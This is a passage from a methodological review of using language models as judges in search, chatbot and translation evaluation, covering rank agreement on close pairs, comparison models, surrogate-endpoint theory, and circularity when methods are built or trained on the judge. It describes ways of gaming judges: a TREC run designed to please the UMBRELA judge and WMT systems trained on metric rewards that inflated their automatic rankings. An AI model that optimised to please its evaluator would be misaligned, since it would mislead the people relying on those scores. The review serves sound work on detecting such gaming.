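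They nevertheless advised against replacing the assessors, mainly because search engines serve people, so only people can say which results are useful. They also worried that a model's errors might be systematic in ways nobody could inspect, and that developers might build the judge into the systems it grades. One of their results pointed to a problem with similar systems, since significance tests separated 74% of the pairs of systems with human labels but only 69% with GPT-3.5's. Most of the team preferred that models assist human assessors, though they accepted automatic labels for evaluating early prototypes.

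Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, that labels from their judge, UMBRELA, "can replace fully manual judgments" for ranking systems. UMBRELA prompts GPT-4o to grade each result from 0 to 3. They studied 77 sets of results that 19 teams had submitted to TREC 2024, and assessors at NIST independently labelled the results for 27 queries. Tau between the ranking based on UMBRELA's labels and the ranking based on the assessors' labels was 0.89 when scoring the top 20 results for each query, and 0.94 for the top 100.

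Clarke and Dietz (2024), who had both worked on the 2023 paper, disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They reanalysed the data and confirmed the overall tau of 0.89, but found that it fell to 0.51 among the assessors' top 20 systems and 0.56 among their top 15. The judge put about a quarter of the pairs in the top 20 in the wrong order. The assessors ranked the judge's top system fifth, and the judge ranked theirs sixth. The judge ranked one system fifth that the assessors ranked only 28th, because its developers had designed it to exploit the judge. That system was outside the assessors' top 20, so it can't explain the low taus.

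Part of the drop may come from noise in the reference ranking rather than from the judge. The assessors labelled only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences may be statistical noise. In Upadhyay and colleagues' data, tau for all systems averaged 0.81 with random sets of 18 queries and 0.77 with nine, so it would probably have been higher with 100 queries than with 27. Selecting the top 20 by the assessors' labels adds to the problem, because some systems got into that group partly through lucky labels that a judge can't be expected to reproduce.

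Mathur and colleagues' work on translation supports this reply to some extent. The organisers of the 2019 WMT competition had found that metrics agreed less with people on the best systems. Mathur and colleagues moved a window of four or eight systems up the whole ranking and found that the correlation was unstable everywhere, with no consistent trend. On German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 on the top four. The correlation among the top systems may therefore be no lower than in any other small group of similar systems. For the TREC data, separate taus for places 21 to 40 and 41 to 60 would show whether agreement is unusually low at the top.

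Noise from the choice of systems is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The Fisher interval for a tau of 0.51 with 20 systems runs from 0.23 to 0.71, well below 0.89. The difference between 0.51 and 0.56, however, is within the noise. To separate the judge's errors from the assessors', NIST would need a second team to label the same 27 queries. If the two human rankings also agreed at only about 0.5 among the top 20, the judge would already be near the noise ceiling. Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the time and money for this. Until someone does it, the evidence supports using the judge to sort a varied field of systems, but not to decide which one is the new best.

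Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tried to avoid the problem of noisy labels by using existing human labels to build six artificial search systems. One put the results in the ideal order, and the others swapped a few good results with bad ones. According to the human labels, every pair of systems differed by a statistically significant amount. Gemini 1.5 Pro still reversed three of the 15 pairs on one set of queries and one on another. This is better evidence that judges miss real differences, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers used the same labels to build and score the systems. A second human assessor who disagreed with some of the labels might also have reversed pairs.

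Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, relied on the overall tau to test Jev, a model that returns structured decisions instead of text. Tau was between 0.90 and 0.93 on two collections with 15 and 16 search systems. Because this met the usual 0.9 threshold, they concluded that Jev's rankings were equivalent to the human ones. Eight of the 15 systems were versions of BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, with different settings or different parts of the documents indexed. A separate tau for the 28 pairs among those eight would have been more informative for anyone tuning such a system.

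### Agreement on close pairs

A more direct check is to calculate tau only on *close pairs*, pairs of methods whose scores differ by no more than the improvements researchers usually report. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) proposed this in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. They surveyed recent summarisation papers and found that new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. ROUGE-1's overall tau was 0.45 on a dataset with 16 systems and 0.73 on one with 25. For pairs within 0.5 points of each other, it was only 0.08 and 0.00, so ROUGE-1 did little better than chance on differences of the size that papers usually report.

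Deutsch and colleagues were cautious about these numbers because only about 24 pairs in the smaller dataset were that close, and 100 labelled summaries per system may be too few for people to tell similar systems apart. They also argued that even if many reported improvements aren't real, a metric that is right slightly more often than wrong will still lead to better systems over many papers.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, applied the method to eight automatic evaluators of chatbots, using Chatbot Arena's human votes as the reference. The most popular was AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an early GPT-4 Turbo and reports a win rate. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, which trains models on comparisons between answers, reported only AlpacaEval results. AlpacaEval's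 length-controlled version adjusts the win rate for answer length.

| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Typical reported gain | Tau, pairs closer than that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 2 points | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 2 points | 0.32 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | 2 points | −0.14 |
| WildBench | 0.82 | 2 points | Too few pairs |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 2 points | 0.21 |
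| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.5 points | 0.35 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 2 points | 0.08 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 2 points | 0.38 |

A tau of 0.20 means that the evaluator picks the right winner in 60% of pairs. Length-controlled AlpacaEval has the highest overall tau in the table, but several evaluators with lower overall taus do better on close pairs. A group that chose its evaluator by overall tau could easily choose the wrong one for comparing methods of similar quality.

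Part of the drop comes from sources other than the judges. If every verdict is a plain win or loss, a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so even a perfect judge could easily misorder two models that are 2 points apart. The Arena's voters also wrote their own prompts, so some differences between the rankings may come from the prompts.

### The limits of a fixed comparison model

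AlpacaEval compares every model with the same opponent, which limits the range of quality over which it can tell models apart. If two models lose to the opponent on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero and the judge can't rank them, however accurate its individual verdicts are. Ranking them is also much harder if they win only rarely. Suppose B is slightly better than A, by 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If A beats the opponent on 50% of prompts, B beats it on 55%. If A wins on only 5%, B wins on 6%, and researchers need about five times as many prompts to detect the difference.

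An opponent can also be too similar to the tested model. If both come from the same base model with slightly different training, their answers may be so alike that the judge can't reliably choose between them.

Xu and colleagues showed that the choice of opponent matters even without an AI judge. Using 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, they ranked models by their win rates against a single opponent, once for each of the ten most common models. These rankings had a tau of between 0.40 and 0.58 with the official Arena ranking. Part of the disagreement is noise, because each ranking used only a fraction of the votes. But the opponent with the most votes, about 7,400, gave the lowest tau. This opponent, the same GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval uses, was the best of the ten for ranking models in the top quarter but did worse on the other models.

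With an AI judge, the pattern was less clear. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval with 20 different opponents and 46 tested models. The average tau was between 0.71 and 0.75 whether the opponents came from the top, the middle or the bottom of the Arena ranking, and on close pairs it never exceeded 0.14. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 newer models with several judges and found that agreement with the human ranking was highest with opponents of middling quality and lower with stronger or weaker ones. A middling opponent is a reasonable default for a varied set of models, but a group that compares only strong models should probably choose a stronger one.

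Using several opponents may help. WildBench uses three, from different parts of the quality range. When Xu and colleagues used each one alone, none had a tau above zero on close pairs, but the average of all three reached 0.45. Using all three took three times as many judgements as using one. When they divided AlpacaEval's normal number of judgements among several opponents, they found no consistent improvement.

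### Does selecting close pairs make every judge look bad?

One objection is that selecting pairs with small gaps itself lowers the correlation. Any judge that makes errors will misrank pairs more often when it scores them almost equally, so we may learn nothing new from a low tau on those pairs.

A rough calculation suggests the objection is largely right about AlpacaEval. The win rates that Xu and colleagues list for 20 models imply a standard deviation of about 16 points in the gaps between models. If the gaps and the judge's errors are both normally distributed, an overall tau of 0.87 implies an error of about 3.4 points in a typical gap. For pairs that such a judge scores less than 2 points apart, the expected tau is about 0.23, close to the observed 0.20. The drop therefore doesn't show that the judge has special difficulty with similar models, because errors of the same size everywhere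 would produce nearly the same result.

The objection doesn't help a researcher whose new model leads by 2 points, because that lead is still smaller than the judge's typical error, whatever causes the error. It does mean that researchers shouldn't treat the drop from 0.87 to 0.20 as a discovery about the judge. Comparing several judges on close pairs, or one judge with a second set of human labels, is more useful.

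In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) take the objection further, arguing that common tests of judges, such as agreement with human choices and consistency when the answers swap places, mostly measure performance on pairs of similar quality. Errors on those pairs are expected and have little effect on the accuracy of the overall ranking. A simulation and two collections of human-rated texts supported this, and Brocai and Becker warn that such tests may lead people to reject capable judges. They are right if the goal is to rank methods that vary widely in quality, but errors on similar pairs are the only ones that matter when choosing between the two best methods. They recommend reporting results separately for different gaps in quality, which works for both purposes.

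In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found the same problem with single outputs. A judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, and among answers to the same prompt it was 0.27. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. In a test with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised that share from 21% to 61%. Direct comparisons might also help with close pairs of methods, though Landesberg didn't test that.

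### How to check close pairs and quality tiers

Researchers can do the whole check with the scores they already have from the main test.

1. Choose the gap from reported improvements on the same judge's scale, or from the group's own past improvements. Two points on a judge that exaggerates differences may be a much smaller true difference than two points on another.
2. Sort the pairs of methods by the gap between their judge scores, and calculate tau separately for each range of gaps. This shows how far to trust a lead of a given size. To compare several judges, sort by the gap in true scores instead, so that every judge faces the same pairs.
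3. Divide the methods into tiers of equal size by true score, and calculate tau within each tier. A low tau in the top tier means little if the other tiers are just as low.
4. State the number of pairs behind every tau. For a judge that guesses on 15 unrelated pairs, tau has a standard deviation of 0.26. Xu and colleagues left out several WildBench results because they had fewer than 15 pairs. Their tau of −1.00 for MixEval-Hard on pairs less than 0.3 points apart probably also comes from very few pairs.
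5. Mark the pairs that the true labels can't separate either, using a significance test on the true scores. Report them separately, because a disagreement on such a pair isn't clear evidence of an error.
6. Spend any further labelling budget on close pairs, with people comparing the two methods' outputs side by side.

Xu and colleagues published the WildBench and Arena scores of 21 models, which is enough to try most of these steps. The table uses WildBench's average over its three opponents.

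| Gap in WildBench score | Pairs | Right | Wrong | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 2 to 5 points | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 10 points | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 points or more | 171 | 168 | 1 | 0.98 |

(Two pairs in the last row have equal Arena scores.) The overall tau is 0.90, mostly because 171 of the 210 pairs are easy. Nine of the ten errors are among the other 39. The promising tau of 0.45 for gaps under 2 points comes from only 11 pairs, and random guessing would get at least eight of them right about 11% of the time.

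When the models are divided into three tiers of seven by Arena score, the errors follow almost the same pattern as in the example with 20 methods. WildBench orders all 147 pairs from different tiers correctly, and its ten errors are all within tiers. But the top tier has only two errors, while the middle and bottom tiers have four each, so the drop in agreement at the top that Clarke and Dietz found in search evaluation doesn't appear here.

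Three of the ten errors involve models less than 10 Arena points apart, where the better model wins only about 51% of contests. Voters may not be able to tell those models apart either, but checking this would require the margins of error of the Arena scores. The other seven errors involve leads of 15 to 34 points. In the largest, GPT-3.5 Turbo leads Mistral-7B by 34 Arena points, but its WildBench score is almost 9 points lower, a gap more than four times the improvement that papers usually report.

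## Checking methods built or trained with the judge

A judge can rank today's methods well and fail once developers use it to build new ones. *Circularity* means using the same judge, or a similar one, both to build or train a method and to evaluate it. It doesn't require any dishonesty. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), describes how it develops in search research:

1. Researchers compare a judge with human labels on existing methods and find that it ranks them well.
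2. Developers put the judge inside their methods, for example to reorder search results, filter training data or provide a reward during training.
3. The methods improve, for people as well as for the judge, so other developers do the same.
4. The judge now grades outputs that it, or a close relative, helped to select. Its scores partly measure how closely a method follows the judge's opinion, including its mistakes.
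5. Researchers still trust the judge because of the first step, although the methods tested there didn't use it.

An invented example shows why the third and fourth steps can both be true. Suppose a judge correctly grades 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. One method, which answers 60% of questions correctly on a single attempt, makes up to four attempts at each question. It returns the first answer the judge accepts, or the last one if the judge accepts none. The attempts and the judge's errors are independent. A rival method answers 93% of questions correctly without using the judge.

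| Method | True score | Judge score | Wrong answers the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Same method, with the judge choosing among attempts | 91% | 97% | 29% |
| Rival that doesn't use the judge | 93% | 84% | 90% |

The judge has made the original method far better, but it now scores that method 13 points above a rival that is truly better. Most of the method's remaining wrong answers are ones the judge has already accepted. In the judge-bias formula, the true negative rate *q* has fallen from 0.90 to 0.29 for this method and stayed the same for its rival. A validation study that included only the first and third methods would have found nothing wrong.

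This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Clarke and Dietz cite it when they predict that AI judges will agree less with people as more developers build the judges into their search systems.

### Judging and searching as one task

Soboroff argues that circularity is almost inherent in search, because judging relevance and retrieving documents are the same problem. A search engine predicts which documents are relevant to a query, and so does a judge. Researchers treat the judge's predictions as the truth and score the search engine against them, but they could do the reverse. If a model were an excellent judge of relevance, developers could use it as the search engine. Running a large model on every document is currently too expensive, but Soboroff expects better hardware and smaller models to solve that.

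The judge therefore limits what researchers can measure. Suppose ten documents are relevant to a query, and a judge recognises eight of them but also accepts two irrelevant ones. A search engine that returns the judge's ten documents gets a perfect score, although two of its results are irrelevant. A better engine that returns the ten relevant documents scores only 8 out of 10. Soboroff proves that, in general, no ranking can score higher than one that orders the documents by their labels. He concludes that a new model that improves on the judge will look worse than the judge.

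Soboroff accepts that the same limit applies to human labels. An engine that corrects an assessor's mistakes loses points for it. He considers this limit more acceptable because search engines are supposed to understand documents as well as people do, so human performance is at least the right target.

The argument is strongest for methods that are about as good as the judge or better. A judge that is far from perfect can still correctly rank methods that are all much weaker than it is, provided its errors don't favour some of them. Soboroff also makes an exception for judges that have information the methods lack, such as a judge fine-tuned on human labels for the same queries. A judge grading maths answers has a similar advantage if it has a verified answer key that the methods can't see.

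### A run designed to please the judge

Clarke and Dietz had direct evidence that developers can exploit a judge. A team from the University of Waterloo submitted a set of search results called uwc1 to TREC 2024, where the judge was UMBRELA, a prompt for GPT-4o. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. They ranked the documents first by the comparisons and then by the grades.

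This was the system that UMBRELA ranked fifth and the human assessors ranked 28th. The team used the same language model as UMBRELA but took its prompt from the 2023 study by Faggioli and colleagues, so keeping UMBRELA's exact prompt secret would not have protected the judge.

The same team's other submission, uwc2, supports using judges inside methods. The team had a language model grade and reorder the competition's baseline results. This moved the baseline from ninth to fourth place in the human assessors' ranking and from seventh to third in UMBRELA's, a similar gain. So a judge doesn't necessarily overrate a method that uses a model's relevance grades, and researchers have to measure whether it does.

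Neither result is strong evidence of how common the problem is. The two submissions came from one team, people graded them on only 27 queries, and the team built uwc1 specifically to expose the weakness.

### When every method uses the judge

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team adopted UMBRELA. They reordered each submitted system's results by UMBRELA's grades, then ranked the reordered systems twice, once with the same grades and once with the human labels. The reordering consistently improved the systems according to the human labels, but the two rankings agreed much less than they had before the reordering.

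| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, reordered by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

The judge's scores were also much higher than the human ones, and made the task look nearly solved. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 from the judge on NDCG, a measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. The same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

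The −0.40 is the weakest evidence in the table because it comes from only five systems. The judge ordered three of the ten pairs correctly and seven incorrectly, and tau for a random order of five systems has a standard deviation of 0.41. The drop from 0.84 to 0.63 among 60 systems is much stronger evidence, because the share of reversed pairs rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top 20, where agreement was already poor, the reordering made little difference.

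The simulation probably doesn't isolate favouritism. All the systems received the same treatment, so none gained the advantage that the method in the invented example had over its rival. Reordering every system by the same grades also makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank. A more informative simulation would reorder only half of the systems and check whether the judge then ranked that half too high.

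However, reordering is a simple way to use a judge. Clarke and Dietz expect developers to find more refined ways, such as training on the judge's labels, and the simulation doesn't cover those.

### Judges that prefer other models' choices

A judge may favor a method even if the method's developers never used that judge. Balog and colleagues had Gemini models judge search systems that reordered results with other language models, mostly versions of T5 and UL2. They compared these systems with six artificial ones they had built from human labels.

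On the 2019 queries, the ideal order scored 0.89 with human labels, and the best system based on a language model scored 0.75. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the ideal order 0.86 and gave all seven systems based on language models higher scores, between 0.88 and 0.95. The pattern was the same on the 2020 queries. When Balog and colleagues ranked all 14 systems, including a keyword baseline, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tau with the human ranking was only 0.08 for 2019 and 0.14 for 2020, so it reversed 42 and 39 of the 91 pairs. Among the artificial systems alone, tau was 0.60 and 0.87. The judge ranked systems of one kind reasonably well but was very inaccurate when it compared the two kinds.

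Balog and colleagues call this a clear bias toward systems based on language models. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the ideal order was built and scored with the same labels, which may have inflated its lead over the real systems. To measure the bias properly, researchers would need to build the ideal order from one assessor's labels and score it with another's.

The result seems to come from the judge and the rankers assessing relevance in similar ways. The judge's known preference for its own writing doesn't explain it, since all the systems ranked the same existing passages. Balog and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't rate the rewritten versions higher. A group that checks a judge only for favouritism toward text by its own model would miss this similarity.

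### Translation systems trained on the metrics

The 2025 WMT translation competition was close to a natural experiment. The organisers first published an automatic ranking and later replaced it with a human one. Some teams had trained their systems on the kind of metrics used for the automatic ranking.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined up to five scores for most language pairs. Two came from a judging prompt called GEMBA-ESA, run with GPT-4.1 and with Command A. The others came from three networks trained to predict human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues warned that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward model, which might have inflated their systems' scores.

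The warning was justified. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results for 16 language pairs with human ratings. The automatic ranking had used these metrics for 14 of those pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in all 14. Among the machine systems that people rated, its median place was fourth. It came first for English–Korean, seventh for English–Japanese and 13th for English–Egyptian Arabic. Human raters ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall.

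Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with rewards from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of one of the ranking metrics, and from a GEMBA prompt run with DeepSeek V3. The system came first in the ranking, even though the organisers ran the prompt with two other models and averaged several metrics.

The table gives some of the large moves, with places counted among the machine systems that people rated.

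| System | Language pair | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | English–Japanese | 1 | 7 |
| In2x | English–Japanese | 2 | 12 |
| CommandA-WMT | Czech–German | 2 | 8 |
| Mistral-Medium | English–Japanese | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 4 | English–Czech | 15 | 8 |

The first three systems are competition entries whose developers either used metrics in training or used techniques that usually rely on metrics. The last two are general language models that the organisers ran with a plain prompt.

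Besides Shy-hunyuan-MT, 13 of the rated entries chose among candidate translations using quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding, which usually picks the candidate that a metric rates as closest to the others. The published tables allow each of these 14 entries to be compared with each general model or online service that the organisers added. English–Egyptian Arabic is best left out because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect, which is a different kind of failure. Across the other 13 language pairs, people preferred the organisers' system in 412 comparisons, and the automatic ranking reversed 126 of these (31%). People preferred the entry in 254 comparisons, and the automatic ranking reversed only nine (4%).

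Noise is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. But training on metrics may not be the only cause, since the groups are rough and the metrics may also underrate general models for other reasons, such as their freer translations.

Command A allows a tighter comparison, because people rated both the general model and CommandA-WMT, a version tuned for the competition, in seven of the 14 language pairs. The automatic ranking placed the tuned version higher in all seven. People preferred it in five, so the tuning usually helped. For Czech–German they slightly preferred the original, and for Egyptian Arabic they gave the original 74 points out of 100 and the tuned version 35.

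Some of the individual metrics failed worse than others. For Egyptian Arabic, the five systems that GPT-4.1 scored highest were also the five that people rated highest, and Shy-hunyuan-MT wasn't among them. XCOMET-XL, a smaller version of the metric used in Shy-hunyuan-MT's training reward, scored that system far above every other. Researchers who combine several judges should therefore look at each judge's ranking separately before averaging.

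### Whether safeguards can keep up

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes the pessimistic case that developers can copy any safeguard. If researchers average several judges, developers can train against the same average. Varying the prompt doesn't change what the model rates as good, and judges from different families learned from much of the same text. Human judgement is the only exception, because developers can't build it into a method as a reusable part.

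That goes somewhat too far. A developer can't directly train against a judge that researchers keep private and use only once, and the Arabic results suggest that a judge less closely related to the reward can still detect a problem. But a private judge may agree with the one the developer used, as Gemini did with T5. A separate judge therefore reduces the risk, but researchers need human labels to measure how much.

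Dietz therefore sets four conditions for trusting a judge. It should be independent of the methods it judges. It should answer narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall grade. It should rely on human-made material that a model couldn't guess from the query, such as a list of facts that a good answer must contain. And researchers should keep comparing it with new human labels. Researchers can arrange the last three themselves, but the first depends on what developers do. Dietz admits that the third is also getting harder to meet, as models can guess more of what people would write.

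### How to test for circularity

The main addition to an ordinary validation study is to include methods that use the judge and see whether the judge treats them differently.

1. *Record how developers built each method.* Ask whether they used the judge, a model from its family, its prompt or labels that it produced. Ask about training data and the selection of outputs as well as rewards. A developer who filtered training data with the judge a year ago may not think of the method as using it.

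2. *Include several methods that use the judge.* If none exist yet, make some. Take a few existing methods, let the judge choose the best of several outputs for each item, and have people label the outputs of both versions. The comparison of each method with its own copy is especially useful, because the two differ only in the use of the judge. If people see a gain of 3 points and the judge sees 12, the judge will probably overrate any method built this way.

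3. *Compare the errors of the two groups.* Calculate the judge bias for each method, then compare the mean for the methods that use the judge with the mean for the others. To see whether the difference could be luck, reassign the group labels in every possible way. With five methods that use the judge and ten that don't, there are 3,003 ways, and the p-value is the share that give a difference at least as large as the real one. This treats the methods as independent, so five versions of one chatbot count for much less than five separate ones.

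4. *Look at pairs with one method from each group.* Calculate how often the judge reverses the pair when the method that uses it is truly worse, and how often when it is truly better. Counting only the direction of the errors can mislead. If the methods that use the judge are worse in most pairs, even random errors will mostly favour them. The two rates should be similar if the pairs are about equally close. In the WMT data they were 31% and 4%.

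5. *Keep separate judges for development and evaluation.* The evaluation judge should come from a different model family and have a different prompt, and nobody should use it to choose between versions during development. It needs its own validation against true labels. If the development judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's stay flat, further tuning is probably teaching the method to please the first judge.

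6. *Repeat the validation with new methods and new labels.* A sensible time is whenever developers start using the judge in a new way, or before a result that matters. The old methods can stay in the set for comparison, but they can't replace current ones.

The last step is the most expensive, and some researchers are building shared infrastructure for it. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing judges on entries to several current competitions, in which programs search for documents and write answers that cite them. The judges grade new entries before the human labels exist, so their developers can't have trained them on those labels. The organisers delay the release of the labels and can hide which team submitted which entry. Developers can submit a judge as a runnable program, so researchers can test the same judge on next year's methods and see whether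 it agrees with people less than before.

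## When agreement is evidence of validity

A judge can reproduce the reference ranking without measuring what the true labels measure. Suppose the newer chatbots in a test are both more accurate and wordier than the older ones. A judge that scores only length will rank them almost as experts do, but it will misrank a chatbot that is accurate and brief. Whether a high tau justifies trusting the judge with other methods therefore depends on why the two rankings agree. Psychologists and medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades.

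### Kinds of validity

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguished four types of validation. In *predictive* and *concurrent* validation, researchers correlate test scores with a criterion, an independent measure of what they care about. They collect the criterion later in predictive validation and at about the same time as the test in concurrent validation. *Content* validation checks whether the test covers its subject. *Construct* validation is for qualities such as anxiety, for which no single criterion is good enough.

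A rank correlation between a judge and human labels is evidence of *criterion validity*, so it is only as good as the labels. "Helpfulness" and "safety" are closer to constructs, because votes and expert grades are also imperfect measures of them. For constructs, Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions of very different criteria than of similar ones. A judge of medical advice that agrees with doctors' grades, an answer key and patients' later health has better support than one that agrees with three sets of crowd votes.

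Different ways of measuring the same quality should agree (*convergent validity*). Campbell and Fiske added in 1959 that measures of different qualities should agree less (*discriminant validity*), a requirement that people who test judges often skip. Suppose a judge and a group of experts each rate several chatbots for accuracy and politeness. The judge's accuracy ratings correlate at 0.80 with the experts' accuracy ratings but at 0.95 with its own politeness ratings, while the experts' two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.40. The judge is probably rating its overall impression of each chatbot both times. A study that collected only accuracy ratings would have found the 0.80 correlation and missed this problem.

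Later researchers built elaborate statistical models for such tables of correlations. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to converge and can't always separate the quality being measured from the way of measuring it. With only 10 or 20 methods, researchers probably can't do better than reading the table by eye.

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden set a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation isn't enough. Children's shoe size correlates with their reading ability because both increase with age, but teaching a child to read doesn't change the child's shoe size. If larger language models give answers that are both better and longer, a judge that responds only to length will agree with experts. To find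 out what a judge responds to, researchers have to change the attribute and see whether the score changes.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has the most developed theory of this problem because drug trials often can't wait for the outcome that matters, such as survival. Researchers instead measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour shrinkage. A judge's score replaces a true label for the same reason.

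In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint, a definition that *Informed decision‐making* quotes in full. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applied to relapses in multiple sclerosis:

1. The treatment improves the true endpoint.
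2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true endpoint are correlated.
4. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no further significant effect on the true endpoint.

The fourth condition is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. For a judge, this means that once we know the judge's score for an output, knowing which method produced it gives us no more information about its true label.

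This is a useful way to think about judge bias but a poor practical test. A small study can meet the fourth condition because it has too little data to detect the remaining effect. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of power as one reason statisticians looked for alternatives. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that the conditions don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so meeting them doesn't establish causation.

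The fourth condition is also too strict for ranking. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 90% of wrong ones, whichever method produced them. If method A is right 90% of the time and method B 50%, the judge accepts 82% of A's outputs and 50% of B's, so it ranks them correctly. But an accepted output is correct 99% of the time if it came from A and 90% of the time if it came from B. The judge therefore fails the condition, because knowing the method still helps predict whether an accepted output is correct.

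### Agreement across patients and across trials

In 1998 Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs separated two questions that Prentice's conditions mix together: whether patients with a better surrogate result also have a better outcome, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Answering the second question requires many trials.

A doctor advising one patient needs to answer the patient question, while a regulator approving a drug needs to answer the trial question. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* lists surrogates that researchers have studied in both ways. Disease-free survival proved a good surrogate for overall survival after surgery for colon cancer. In breast cancer, researchers couldn't show that having no detectable cancer left after pre-surgery treatment was a good surrogate for later survival without relapse or other events. In most advanced solid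 tumours, tumour shrinkage failed as a surrogate for overall survival.

The parallel with judges is close.

| Medicine | AI judges |
|---|---|
| Patient | Item, with one method's output |
| Treatment and control | A new method and the one it would replace |
| Surrogate endpoint | Judge's score |
| True endpoint | True label |
| Agreement across patients | Item-level agreement |
| Agreement across trials | How well the judge's gap between two methods predicts the true gap, over many pairs |

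Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the theory to changes in AI products, such as a revised prompt or a different model. He points out that ranking unrelated models doesn't quite match the last row. Twenty chatbots from different companies differ in nearly everything, whereas a developer wants to know whether one change to one chatbot helps. A judge could be good at ranking the twenty chatbots but useless for evaluating that change. The closest equivalent to a set of trials is a set of past changes, each with a judge score and a true score before and after.

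Schultzberg proves that neither agreement within trials nor agreement across trials implies the other. The judge that failed Prentice's fourth condition but ranked A and B correctly shows one direction. For the other, suppose that a judge scores only length and that users also care only about length. Users of a research assistant like longer answers, while users of a voice assistant like shorter ones. Within each product, length fully explains users' satisfaction. But if half the products are research assistants and half are voice assistants, a change that raises the judge's score is as likely to annoy users as to please them.

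In practice the two kinds of agreement may still be correlated. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) compared 69 short-term business metrics with a slow measure of long-term value across 262 online experiments. The more closely a metric was related to long-term value among individual customers, the more closely it tended to track that value across experiments (Spearman correlation 0.65). The study didn't test AI judges, but its result suggests that item-level agreement is somewhat useful when researchers have nothing better.

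Provenzano also shows that chance features of a shared sample can make two metrics appear to agree. If a sample happens to contain customers who spend a lot, both the short-term and the long-term metric go up. When he used the same customers to make a decision and to measure its benefit, the standard selection rule's measured benefit was 0.562, compared with 0.249 when he used separate customers. A judge and human raters who score the same 50 outputs are also affected by the same sampling luck, so their rankings may agree better with each other than either would with a ranking from new outputs. The effect should be small with many hundreds of items.

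### The surrogate paradox

A well-known failure of a surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. After confirming that drug treatment suppressed their extra beats, the trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, the number of extra beats, but more than doubled the death rate. According to the 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

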